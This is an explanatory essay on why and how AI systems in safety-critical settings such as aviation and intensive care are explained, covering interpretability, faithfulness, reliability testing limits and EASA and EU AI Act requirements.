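# Explanation as a precondition for deploying AI in critical systems, and the forms explanations take

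## What does it mean to explain an AI system, and to whom?

Explainable AI is a field of research and engineering that tries to give people usable information about how and why AI systems produce their outputs. The field goes back to the 1970s, when MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. Most current AI systems have no such rules to list. They are trained on data, and often not even their developers can state in plain terms why a given input leads to a given output.

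That gap matters most in critical systems, such as flight controls, ventilators and power grids, whose failure can cause death, injury or the loss of an essential service. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses a broader definition that includes any system that directly affects human well-being, life or liberty, including software that informs prison sentences. Many engineers and regulators hold that an AI system should not be widely used in these settings until people can find out why it produces its outputs. Others think good enough performance in tests should be sufficient. The two groups often mean different things by "explanation" and often have different recipients in mind.

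### Trained models and why they are opaque

As McDermid and colleagues describe it, developers of conventional software for critical systems start from written requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, and test the parts as they put them together. In machine learning, developers instead choose a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and collect examples for which they know the right answer. A training algorithm repeatedly runs the examples through the formula, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the numbers to shrink the difference. The trained model is the formula with its final numbers, and nobody writes down the rule that those numbers implement.

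A toy model makes this concrete. Suppose that an aircraft engine has an alarm with three inputs, or features: vibration V, temperature T and oil-pressure drop P, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The alarm computes a score:

score = 3V + 2T + P + 2VT

The alarm sounds when the score is 5 or more. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 2 are the weights. The last term multiplies vibration by temperature, so a given rise in vibration adds more to the score when the engine is hot. Anyone who knows school algebra can work out whether the alarm will sound for any set of readings.

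A large neural network also runs on simple arithmetic, but with millions or billions of weights. Its owner can print every one of them. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) grant that such a printout is in a sense a complete account of the network, but point out that for all but trivial problems nobody could understand or use it. In their technical specification on explainability, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) likewise count a model as interpretable only if a person can understand its structure, and they note that a structure with millions of parameters does not usually meet this requirement.

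A recent experiment suggests how little a network's raw weights reveal, even to a very capable reader. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play three simple computer games and gave the weights, about 17,000 numbers per network, to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model. Astra had no tools and no way to run the networks. It recovered the layout of the board in every run, down to the nine holes of a Whac-A-Mole game, but mostly missed how the games worked. For example, it said the Whac-A-Mole player collects moles by stepping on them, but the player actually whacks them with the "do nothing" action.

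Astra had also written the weights of a different network itself, for the game Breakout, and that network was quite readable. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were not zero. Two language models, working separately, translated it into ordinary code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tried. The comparison is not quite fair, since the translators could analyse the weights with code and Astra, reading the trained networks, could not. Still, it suggests that the number of weights only partly explains why trained networks are hard to read. Someone designing a network by hand can give each part a specific function, whereas ordinary training spreads the computation across nearly all the weights and leaves no description of what each part does.

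*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between models that are black boxes because they are too complex for anyone to follow and those that are black boxes because their owners keep them private. Her example of a private one is a tool that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, whose documentation suggests that its workings are not especially complex. Publishing those workings would let people understand the tool, but publishing a large network would do little to explain it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that complexity also makes the training process opaque. Training is sensitive to the starting weights and the choice of data in ways that researchers find hard to anticipate, even with full access to the process.

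### Explanation and explainability

An explanation is information that a person receives about how or why a system produced an output. Explainability is the system's capacity to supply such information. Certifiers have to judge explainability because they approve a system before it has given most of its explanations.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the two words in the same way in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. It defines AI explainability as the "capability to provide the human with understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with a suitable level of detail and suitable timing. Nearly all of these requirements depend on the recipient. A plot of a network's internal activity may be exactly what an engineer needs but mean nothing to a pilot. An investigator can wait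 weeks for an analysis, while in a cockpit it would be useless after ten seconds.

EASA expected the wording to evolve with research and is now revising the guidance. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June and took comments until 12 August. In a September paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) treated explainability and transparency together, as the information that users, organisations and authorities need in order to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. This is looser than the 2024 definition, because it would cover a list of the conditions in which the engine alarm is unreliable, even though such a list does not show how the alarm produced any particular result.

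McDermid and colleagues point out a limit to all of these definitions. A technical method can show that a model gives vibration a large weight, but not that it was reasonable to build the model that way. Someone has to ask the people who chose the data, set the balance between missed faults and false alarms, and decided that the result was good enough.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

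Some models are interpretable, meaning they are simple enough for a person to read their reasoning directly. The engine alarm and a short list of rules are both examples. If a model is opaque, developers can train it and then apply a separate method to explain it, such as fitting a simpler model that imitates it. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation.

The field uses "interpretable" and "explainable" inconsistently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) uses them interchangeably, and ISO/IEC puts both under "explainability". Separating the terms is useful for critical systems because interpretable models and post-hoc explanations carry different risks. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the two cannot disagree, whereas a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can misdescribe it.

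Interpretable models have problems too. Mumuni and Mumuni describe the usual trade-off, in which rule lists and linear formulas are easier to read than deep networks but less accurate on complex tasks. They add that simple models do compete on simpler problems. They also warn that a readable formula can mislead when its features are correlated. An engine that shakes badly probably also runs hot, and if vibration and temperature nearly always rise together, the training data give little basis for dividing the credit between them. The weights 3 and 2 would then be easy to read but a poor guide to what each measurement contributes.

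Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single output, such as why an alarm sounded at 14:05, while a global explanation covers the whole model, including what makes the alarm sound in general. The formula above provides both. McDermid and colleagues report that for complex models, local methods are far more common than global ones. This is a problem for certifiers, who care about how a system will behave on all future flights.

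### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. People can find an explanation clear, sensible and persuasive even if it is not faithful at all.

The engine alarm shows how easily this happens. Suppose an engineer who has never seen the formula tests the alarm with each reading set to either 0 or 1. The alarm sounds in only two of the eight combinations, those in which vibration and temperature are both 1, so the engineer reports that it sounds when both are high. This rule fits every test and makes mechanical sense, but it omits oil pressure. When vibration and temperature are both 0.7, a 0.6 drop in oil pressure raises the score from 4.48, where the alarm is silent, to 5.08, where it sounds. A pilot who had learned the engineer's rule would not know that oil pressure could affect the alarm.

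More tests would have caught that mistake, but they would not settle every question about faithfulness, because two systems can give identical outputs for every input and compute them differently. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives examples, including a recurrent network in which the input reaches the output through every other unit and a chain in which it travels along a single path. No amount of input and output data gives evidence about which mechanism is at work. This may not matter to a pilot, but it matters a good deal to an engineer who wants to repair or modify the system, because changing a part can have different effects in two systems that used to behave alike.

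Sheh and Monteath argue that infinitely many explanations will fit any decision, but only one matches the process that produced it. They call an explanation "introspective" if it comes from that process and a "post-hoc rationalisation" if it comes from somewhere else, with many methods falling in between. They think rationalisations can be useful. If a service robot does something surprising, a plausible story that helps its user get along with it may be better than a true explanation the user can't follow. But they think it is vital to know which kind of explanation one has when correcting faults, predicting how a critical system will behave or holding people to account, and the end user may be unable to tell.

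The ISO/IEC specification counts either a rationale or a justification as an explanation, provided it is put in terms that people can understand. A rationale identifies what affected the system's decision, while a justification gives sufficient grounds for the decision, whether or not they played any part in it. The specification also allows explanations for end users to put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. A supplier could therefore meet this definition with an account that has little to do with what the model computed. This is a serious weakness in a critical system. The likely result, according to McDermid and colleagues, is that interpretations that look more rigorous and complete than they are will contribute to unjustified trust.

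### Five audiences

How good an explanation is depends on what someone needs to do with it. Five kinds of people have reason to ask for one.

| Audience | For example | When they ask | What they ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Software engineer, data scientist | While building or repairing the system | Where does the model go wrong, and what should I change? |
| Certifier | Aviation authority, medical regulator | Before the system goes into use | Do I have good enough grounds to approve this? |
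| Operator | Pilot, air traffic controller, clinician | While the system is running | Should I act on this output? |
| Investigator | Air accident investigator | After something has gone wrong | Why did the system do that, and could it happen again? |
| Affected person | Patient, loan applicant | Once a decision touches them | Why did I get this result, and can I challenge or change it? |

Institutions group people differently. EASA's concept paper names four groups, which correspond to the first four rows, and leaves out the affected person. That omission is understandable for a cockpit, because passengers do not act on engine alarms, but it would be strange for a hospital. McDermid and colleagues include the affected person as the "prediction-recipient", and ISO/IEC lists an "AI subject". McDermid and colleagues also include insurers, courts and the companies that submit a system for approval.

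Some of these needs overlap. EASA groups developers, certifiers and investigators together because they all want a detailed view of how the system works internally, whereas operators want explanations that fit their immediate task. McDermid and colleagues observe that an operator such as a doctor may have to answer for acting on output that is about somebody else. Affected persons can rarely do anything with a model's internals. ISO/IEC suggest that explanations for them should identify the aspects of the input that they can understand and control.

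An investigator may need to trace an output back to the training data. Sheh and Monteath imagine a military robot that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. One explanation would highlight the parts of the image that the robot relied on. The people in charge would also want to know how the training data led it to rely on those parts, because that might show where else the robot will make the same mistake.

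### Three forms of explanation

The many methods for explaining trained models mostly produce three kinds of explanation. A feature-based explanation shows how much each feature contributed to an output. An example-based explanation presents past or typical cases that resemble the present one or shaped the model's output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output.

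McDermid and colleagues classify counterfactuals as example-based methods because both explain a model through particular inputs. This section separates them because a counterfactual need not be a recorded case. It can be a set of engine readings that no engine has produced, and it is useful because of how those readings differ from the real ones.

The engine alarm can serve as a test for all three because its formula is visible, so anyone can check an explanation against it. In the case to explain, vibration and temperature are at the top of their scales and oil pressure has not dropped (V = 1, T = 1, P = 0). The score is 7, which is 2 above the threshold, so the alarm sounds.

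## Why would explanation be needed before deployment?

A certifier can read the engine alarm's formula and see why a score of 7 sets it off. Nobody can do that with a large neural network, and the case for holding such a network back until people can explain it has six premises:

1. Safety engineers normally check software against a written specification, and a learned model has none that covers its behaviour.
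2. Testing alone cannot show that a system fails as rarely as the most critical uses demand.
3. Test data can contain the same misleading patterns as the training data.
4. Operators who are supposed to overrule a system when it is wrong need some basis for doing so.
5. After an accident, investigators and courts have to work out what happened.
6. Copies of one model all fail in the same way, so wide use multiplies a hidden fault.

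The first two carry most of the weight, and each is fairly easy to answer without the other.

### Incompletely specified problems

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) traces the need for explanation to incompletely specified problems. Developers train a model towards a goal they can measure, which usually leaves out part of what they want. A team building the engine alarm might train it to minimise missed faults and false alarms on recorded flights. The team also wants the alarm to cope with kinds of damage that nobody has recorded and to avoid distracting the crew during take-off. Unless someone quantifies these goals, they affect neither the training nor the test score.

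Failing to anticipate a problem is different from being uncertain about a measurement. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's example, an estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and allow for that. Likewise, if a temperature sensor is accurate to within two degrees, the designers of an engine alarm can add a margin. They cannot add a margin for engine damage they have not thought of.

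Doshi-Velez and Kim expect such gaps in five situations. The first is safety, because nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. The second is ethics, where a lender may want a fair loan model without being able to define fairness completely. Third, a measurable goal can be a poor substitute for the real one, as when a clinical system is optimized for low cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Fourth, two clear goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case. The fifth is science, where researchers want knowledge but cannot fully define it as a target.

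An explanation can reveal the effects of these gaps, but Doshi-Velez and Kim present it as only one way of doing so. They note that research on fairness and privacy flourished without interpretability once researchers had formal definitions. On this view, explanation becomes less necessary as people get better at stating what they want.

They also make two exceptions. A system needs no explanation if bad results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use enough to trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance can qualify only for the second reason, because a failure could kill hundreds of people. So high stakes alone do not make explanation necessary. But a new system has no record of real use when someone has to decide whether to approve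 it.

### No specification to check against

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), non-binding guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the usual method for developing complex aircraft systems. Developers define the system's requirements, check that these are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. If engineers wrote the engine alarm this way, they might first require it to sound whenever vibration in a hot engine passes a certain level. A reviewer could then find and check the line of code that implements this requirement.

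A trained alarm has no such line. It can still have requirements, such as catching 99% of bearing faults, and McDermid and colleagues describe developers testing models against such criteria. So the premise is false if it means that learned models have no specification at all. They lack a specification detailed enough to determine the right output for each input, and they lack separate parts that a reviewer can check against it.

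In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) examined their network for predicting whether an intensive care patient on a ventilator will be ready within the next hour to have the breathing tube removed. If staff remove the tube too early, they may have to reinsert it urgently, while leaving it in too long prolongs the risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement was that the prediction be "timely", which does not specify what the network should predict for a particular patient. Developers often use human performance as the standard instead, but Jia and colleagues point out that this varies between clinicians, and even for one clinician over time.

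Jia and colleagues used explanations to fill part of the gap. A feature-based method ranked the network's 25 inputs by their average influence across the dataset. The patient's level of sedation came first, followed by the share of oxygen in the air supplied and the ventilator's mode. Ethnicity, gender and age had almost no influence. Clinicians could recognise sensible factors even though they could not have written a complete rule. The ranking matched a published checklist and the views of the clinicians consulted, so the team included it in a partial safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

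This is a coarse check. If someone raised the engine alarm's threshold from 5 to 7.5, a ranking of the features by weight would still put vibration first, then temperature, then oil pressure, but the alarm would no longer sound at a score of 7.

Jia and colleagues call good performance "necessary but not sufficient" for safety and think that explanations are not sufficient either. They would add methods from conventional software engineering, mathematical proofs of selected properties and, in many cases, clinical trials. Explanation is therefore useful to developers and certifiers because the specification is missing, but other evidence can partly serve the same purpose. McDermid and colleagues doubt that assurance for machine learning will ever be as rigorous as it is for conventional software. This is one reason they think explainability may come to play a larger part in assurance.

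### What testing can show

Enough testing could make up for a missing specification, but nobody can do enough for the most critical aircraft functions. Under the FAA's guideline, a failure that would normally destroy the aircraft or kill many people should have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from a single critical system, and an aircraft has many of these systems.

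Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is about e^(−rn). To rule out a given rate with 95% confidence, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/r

For a rate of one in a billion, n is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years. A single failure during testing would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

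Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a different statistical method. They calculate that if an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, from the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single system that met this target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing.

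Butler and Finelli found one way to shorten the test in theory. If a system handles one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the same test takes about 1.3 years. Flight controls, however, handle ten or more inputs every second, so this method saves no time for them. Faster computers have since made long simulated runs much cheaper, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this leaves doubts about the test set-up, including whether it correctly judges which outputs are right.

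Modest reliability targets are much easier to test. Showing a rate below one failure in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which ten copies could complete in about four months. Medical prediction tools are often wrong far more frequently than that. McDermid and colleagues tested two networks on the ventilator decision, and both were right about 87% of the time. A few hundred cases are enough to measure a 13% error rate. The premise therefore applies strongly to flight controls and reactor protection but much less to most diagnostic software.

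One objection to using these numbers against AI in particular is that conventional software cannot pass such a test either, and airliners depend on it. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems and lets manufacturers rely on a disciplined development process instead. For development errors, EASA likewise translates the target into a required level of confidence in that process.

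Littlewood and Strigini think evidence from the development process is weak. By their formula, if all n of a process's past projects succeeded and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure. The process does give a certifier some evidence, but that evidence depends on written requirements that reviewers can trace into the code. With a learned model, the certifier loses much of it too. The case for explanation is strongest here, because neither testing nor process evidence, its usual substitute, is fully available.

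Explanation can help here only if it supports conclusions about inputs that nobody has tried. The engine alarm's formula does, because all its weights are positive, so a worse reading can never switch the alarm off. The formula also shows that if the temperature sensor breaks and reads 0, the score cannot exceed 3 + 1 = 4, so the alarm can never sound, however badly the engine shakes. No number of test flights with working sensors would reveal this.

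A chart of feature contributions for a large network does not support a definite conclusion, and it does not translate into a failure rate. Certifiers of the most critical systems need some evidence beyond testing, but an explanation would have to be very thorough to provide it. A mathematical proof might provide it without anyone understanding the model as a whole. However, Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that the description may be wrong.

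### Shortcuts that tests miss

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but not in real use. Developers usually test a model on data they held back from training, and if all the data share a quirk, the test data have it too.

Suppose every faulty engine in the alarm's records came from a hot country and every healthy one from a cold country. A model could separate them by temperature alone. It would get a perfect test score without using vibration data, then miss a failing engine in winter. Researchers have found real models that rely on similar shortcuts, and more tests on the same records would not expose such shortcuts.

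The two ventilator networks had similar accuracy scores, 86.5% and 87.1%, but the scores don't show which features each network relied on. McDermid and colleagues applied a feature-based method, which assigned age and gender almost no importance in one network and noticeably more in the other. The network that largely ignored them also relied more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. They conclude that performance alone is not enough to judge whether a model is suitable for a safety-critical role. But they did not show that either network would have failed in use. Age might be relevant to a patient's recovery, and they caution that a model that ignores such features is not necessarily less biased.

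Jia and colleagues used an example-based method on a similar problem. They trained their network with and without patients whose breathing tube had to be reinserted within 48 hours of removal. Overall accuracy changed only slightly, but the version trained with this group wrongly predicted that one test patient was ready to have the tube removed. Three of the 15 training cases that most worsened that prediction came from this group, and the researchers decided to leave the group out. One test patient is weak evidence, and the researchers had already suspected these cases.

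Developers and certifiers can also catch shortcuts by testing a model on data from another hospital or fleet. This can replace explanation if they know what to vary. Explanation is most useful when nobody has guessed what the shortcut might be. For example, a chart showing that the engine alarm depends almost entirely on temperature would prompt someone to test it on cold engines.

### Operators who can overrule the system

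Many safety cases depend on a person stepping in when a system goes wrong. In aviation, the crew must receive information about unsafe conditions in time to correct them. Under FAA guidance, manufacturers should verify in advance that crews will recognise a warning and have a reasonable chance of acting on it successfully. If an approval depends on pilots overruling a faulty engine alarm, the certifier needs evidence that they can tell when it is faulty. Pilots with no basis for doubting the alarm are a weak safeguard, because they can only obey it every time or follow a hunch.

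Operators can have grounds for judging a model's output without an explanation of it. A pilot responding to an alarm could check a separate vibration gauge, or know that the alarm is unreliable in certain conditions. An explanation adds most when the operator has information that the model lacks. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a clinician who has seen the patient and has biopsy results that the model never received. Seeing which factors produced the prediction makes it easier for the clinician to judge whether the missing information should change it.

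Operators can use an explanation only if it arrives before they have to act. The feature charts for the ventilator networks took a minute or two to produce, which may be fast enough on a ward but is too slow for an emergency on take-off. McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers of automated cars would benefit from explanations in the moment at all. Where an approval relies on operators to override the system, they must have grounds for doing so, but explanation is only one source of such grounds, and only experiments can show whether it leads to better decisions.

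### Reconstructing an accident

Investigators and courts ask their questions after something has gone wrong, but they depend on records that somebody must arrange to keep before the system is deployed. If the engine alarm's maker stored the three readings from 14:05 and the version of the formula then in use, anyone can recalculate the score, but no explanation method can recover readings that were never stored.

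The same is true of a large network. With the inputs and the exact weights, investigators can rerun it and apply whatever methods exist by then, including ones invented after deployment. The records are necessary before deployment, but the explanation can come later. Similarly, McDermid and colleagues think it may be justifiable for automated cars to use a more powerful model that drivers cannot follow, provided that it still permits analysis after an incident.

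A rerun may only reproduce the failure, though. That could be enough for a court that needs to establish whether the alarm sounded, but investigators also have to recommend how to prevent the next accident. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make software, and that only another long run without failures seems to give confidence in a repair. This problem is probably worse for learned models, because retraining can change nearly all of a network's weights at once. Without an explanation of the original fault, investigators would have little basis for saying that retraining had removed it.

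### Many copies of one model

Engineers protect aircraft against broken parts by installing spares. This works because separate parts rarely break at the same moment. Identical copies of a model don't protect against its errors, because they all make the same error on the same input.

Butler and Finelli show how much the reliability of redundant programs depends on their errors being independent. Suppose that three programs vote on each output, and each is wrong on one input in a million. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. Three copies of one program will be wrong together on one input in a million, more than 300,000 times as often.

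Using different programs helps less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens partly because some inputs are harder than others and tend to make every version fail. Models trained on the same data would presumably also learn the same shortcuts.

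A fault that is rare in one aircraft becomes regular across a large fleet. If a fault occurs once in a million flight hours, an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year will have it about once every 330 years, but a fleet of 1,000 will have it three times a year. The same is true of any fault at that rate, including human error. But when the aircraft share a model, unusual weather or a bad update could also make many of them fail on the same day.

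On this premise, explanation helps the certifier find a fault before the fleet grows, but a gradual release can do part of that job. Littlewood and Strigini list as one option a less strict target early in a system's life, which they would treat openly as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. A small fleet would also start to build the record of real use that Doshi-Velez and Kim's second exception requires, but slowly. If 100 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours in a year without a failure, the 3/n rule would show only that the failure rate was probably below one in 100,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 flying the same hours could still have 30 failures a year.

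## Do regulators make explanation a condition of approval?

In European aviation, detailed expectations about explaining AI in critical systems exist so far only in guidance and proposals. The EU's AI Act is binding law, but the articles that matter most for critical systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. A US statute exempts some clinical software from medical device regulation if clinicians can review the basis of its advice. A developer could meet much of what these texts require with a model that nobody can explain.

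### Aviation: a key property, but only in guidance

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess". The paper sets out non-binding objectives for companies seeking approval for a learned system. EASA warns that the guidance does not guarantee approval.

The objectives can still become compulsory for a particular aircraft. EASA reports that it already applies its first two AI concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. EASA writes these extra requirements for one product when existing rules do not cover a novel feature, and the applicant must meet them.

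The paper sets separate objectives for "development and post-operation" explainability, which serves engineers, certifiers and investigators, and "operational" explainability, which serves operators.

Evidence about performance comes before explanation. An applicant has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model works well enough on unseen data. EASA calls this work learning assurance and considers explanation impractical without it. EASA also accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective, and may then have to address the remaining risk in other ways. Explainability is therefore a less absolute requirement than the phrase "key property" suggests.

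### EASA's first nine objectives

EASA numbers its explainability objectives, and EXP-01 to EXP-09 cover development and the period after operation. Only the first three concern explanations of the model itself:

- **EXP-01:** List everyone other than the operators who needs explanations, with their roles and expertise.
- **EXP-02:** Describe what each of them needs. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect remaining bias and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour.
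- **EXP-03:** Choose and document methods that meet those needs.

For image-recognition networks, EASA's examples of such methods include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected an output. EASA presents these examples as illustrations and expects research to produce better techniques. These three objectives leave much to the applicant's judgment because they prescribe no method and set no minimum level of faithfulness. A ranking of the engine alarm's features might count towards EXP-02, even though it could not reveal a badly set threshold.

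EXP-04 requires the system to indicate a level of confidence in its output, based on measurements or a calculation of uncertainty. The engine alarm's score would not be enough by itself. A score of 7 is further above the threshold than 5.08, but finding out whether alarms at 7 are right more often would require records of past alarms.

EXP-05 requires the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions for which its developers have established its performance. EASA wants the system to monitor the distribution of inputs as well as their range. A check that every reading lies between 0 and 1 would miss the broken temperature sensor that silences the engine alarm, because the sensor reads 0, but a long run of zeros from a running engine would stand out in the distribution. The crew could then learn that the alarm had become unreliable without anyone explaining how it works. EXP-06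 and EXP-07 add similar checks on the outputs and the confidence level.

EXP-08 requires the system's makers to include the results of these checks in the recorded data. EXP-09 requires them to provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. EASA expects airlines to use this data to monitor whether their crews are using the system safely, and manufacturers to use it to look for drift, a shift in the inputs in service away from those they planned for. Accident investigators would use it to reconstruct what happened.

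Records for investigators should reproduce the order of the system's inputs and outputs and show where its cooperation with the operator broke down. This may require recording voices, or even images of the operator's workstation. Airborne systems need a memory that survives a crash, and recording should start automatically by the time the system starts.

A network that nobody can explain could satisfy EXP-04 to EXP-09. Those six objectives help people judge when to distrust a system and help them study it later. They are probably easier to check than EXP-01 to EXP-03, because a certifier can test whether a monitor detects a broken sensor.

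### How the need changes with the level of automation

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they take from the operator. The table applies EASA's levels to engine systems like the earlier example. These engine examples do not come from EASA.

| Level | Division of authority | Possible engine system | Explanation for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system gathers or analyses information | Warns of a fault | Nothing beyond existing design rules |
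| 1B | The system supports a person's decision | Recommends shutting down the engine | Enough to use the advice in deciding |
| 2A | The system can act, under a person's direction and full oversight | Shuts down the engine while the pilot monitors it and can intervene | Enough to cooperate with the system |
| 2B | The system shares decisions and can reassign tasks with the person | Manages the fault while the pilot flies | Enough to work out a joint plan |
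| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person can override it when alerted | Manages the engines of several drones under one remote supervisor | Enough to decide whether to override |
| 3B | The system decides and acts with nobody supervising | Manages a drone's engines alone | None, because there is no operator |

The simple engine alarm would probably fall under Level 1A, where EASA considers the ordinary cockpit design rules sufficient, even though a pilot might like to know why the alarm sounded at 14:05. From Level 1B upwards, EASA expects explanations designed for the operator, and its further objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-17, cover aspects such as their clarity and level of detail.

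Operational explanations are no longer needed at Level 3B, where no operator remains to catch a mistake. EASA still expects every level to need development and post-operation explainability, with the amount depending mainly on how critical the system is. An unsupervised system would therefore still need to be explainable to its engineers, its certifiers and anyone who investigates its failures. Issue 02 sets no detailed objectives for Level 3, so the table shows only what EASA anticipated for Levels 3A and 3B.

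EASA has since added a Level 0 to its description of the scheme. Level 0 covers systems that analyse information in the background, with no direct users and no link to decisions.

### The most critical systems are excluded

A system's level of automation does not determine how critical it is. A Level 1A display can be safety-critical if pilots depend on it, and a highly automated system may do little harm when it fails.

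Aviation engineers grade the components of aircraft systems by the worst effect an error in them could have, from A, for errors that could contribute to a catastrophe, to D, for minor effects. In the 2024 paper, EASA says it will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B, and it sets similar limits for air traffic systems. For unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns without being given the right answers, it will accept only level D.

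Designers can normally give a component a lower assurance level if an independent backup protects against its failure. EASA does not currently allow this for learned components, so a manufacturer could not get a level A network approved at level C by installing a conventional backup.

Explanation alone would not open the most critical uses to AI. EASA would exclude a learned engine alarm, however well explained, if a missed fault could destroy the aircraft. EASA says this is because it has little operational experience with its guidance and applicants have no accepted way yet to meet some of the more demanding objectives. For unsupervised learning, it gives the example of generalisation bounds, which are limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data. EASA intends to revisit the exclusion as it gains experience.

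### From guidance to rules

EASA took its first step towards binding rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), it is meant to prepare for requirements on AI assistance (Level 1) and on teams of people and AI (Level 2).

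EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* suggest that the proposal keeps much of the concept paper's approach. It covers explainability, robustness and human oversight, initially limits how critical a system may be, and bars safety-related systems from learning while in operation. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions. This position is stricter than EASA's concept paper, which allows some of that risk to be managed in other ways.

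The proposal does not yet connect these specifications to the rules under which EASA approves aircraft, airlines and air traffic services. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the project, lists 17 regulations and sets of rules that EASA intends to amend. A second proposal is supposed to make the connection. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* gives its planned date as 2026, but EASA mentioned only the first proposal in a September 2026 summary of recent work. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, places the rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027. A binding aviation rule on explaining AI therefore seems unlikely before then.

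EASA says its proposed third issue of the concept paper, released in June 2026, extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, including operations with no person present. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules or logic. The two raise different problems of explanation, because a person may be able to read symbolic rules directly, whereas a system trained by trial and error can learn behaviour that nobody demonstrated to it.

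According to EASA's September summary, a software tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, so checking the outputs can replace understanding the tool.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its obligations on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The list includes credit scoring and safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

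Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it dangerous. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its outputs. The words "where applicable" considerably weaken the case that the article imposes a duty to explain, because a provider whose network has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe.

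Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid, but does not require that anyone be able to reconstruct how the model reached its output. A power company might satisfy much of the article with clear limits, a working stop button and staff trained to recognise unreliable readings.

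Providers will have to meet both articles before they put a system on the market, which makes usable information a condition of sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed that condition because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

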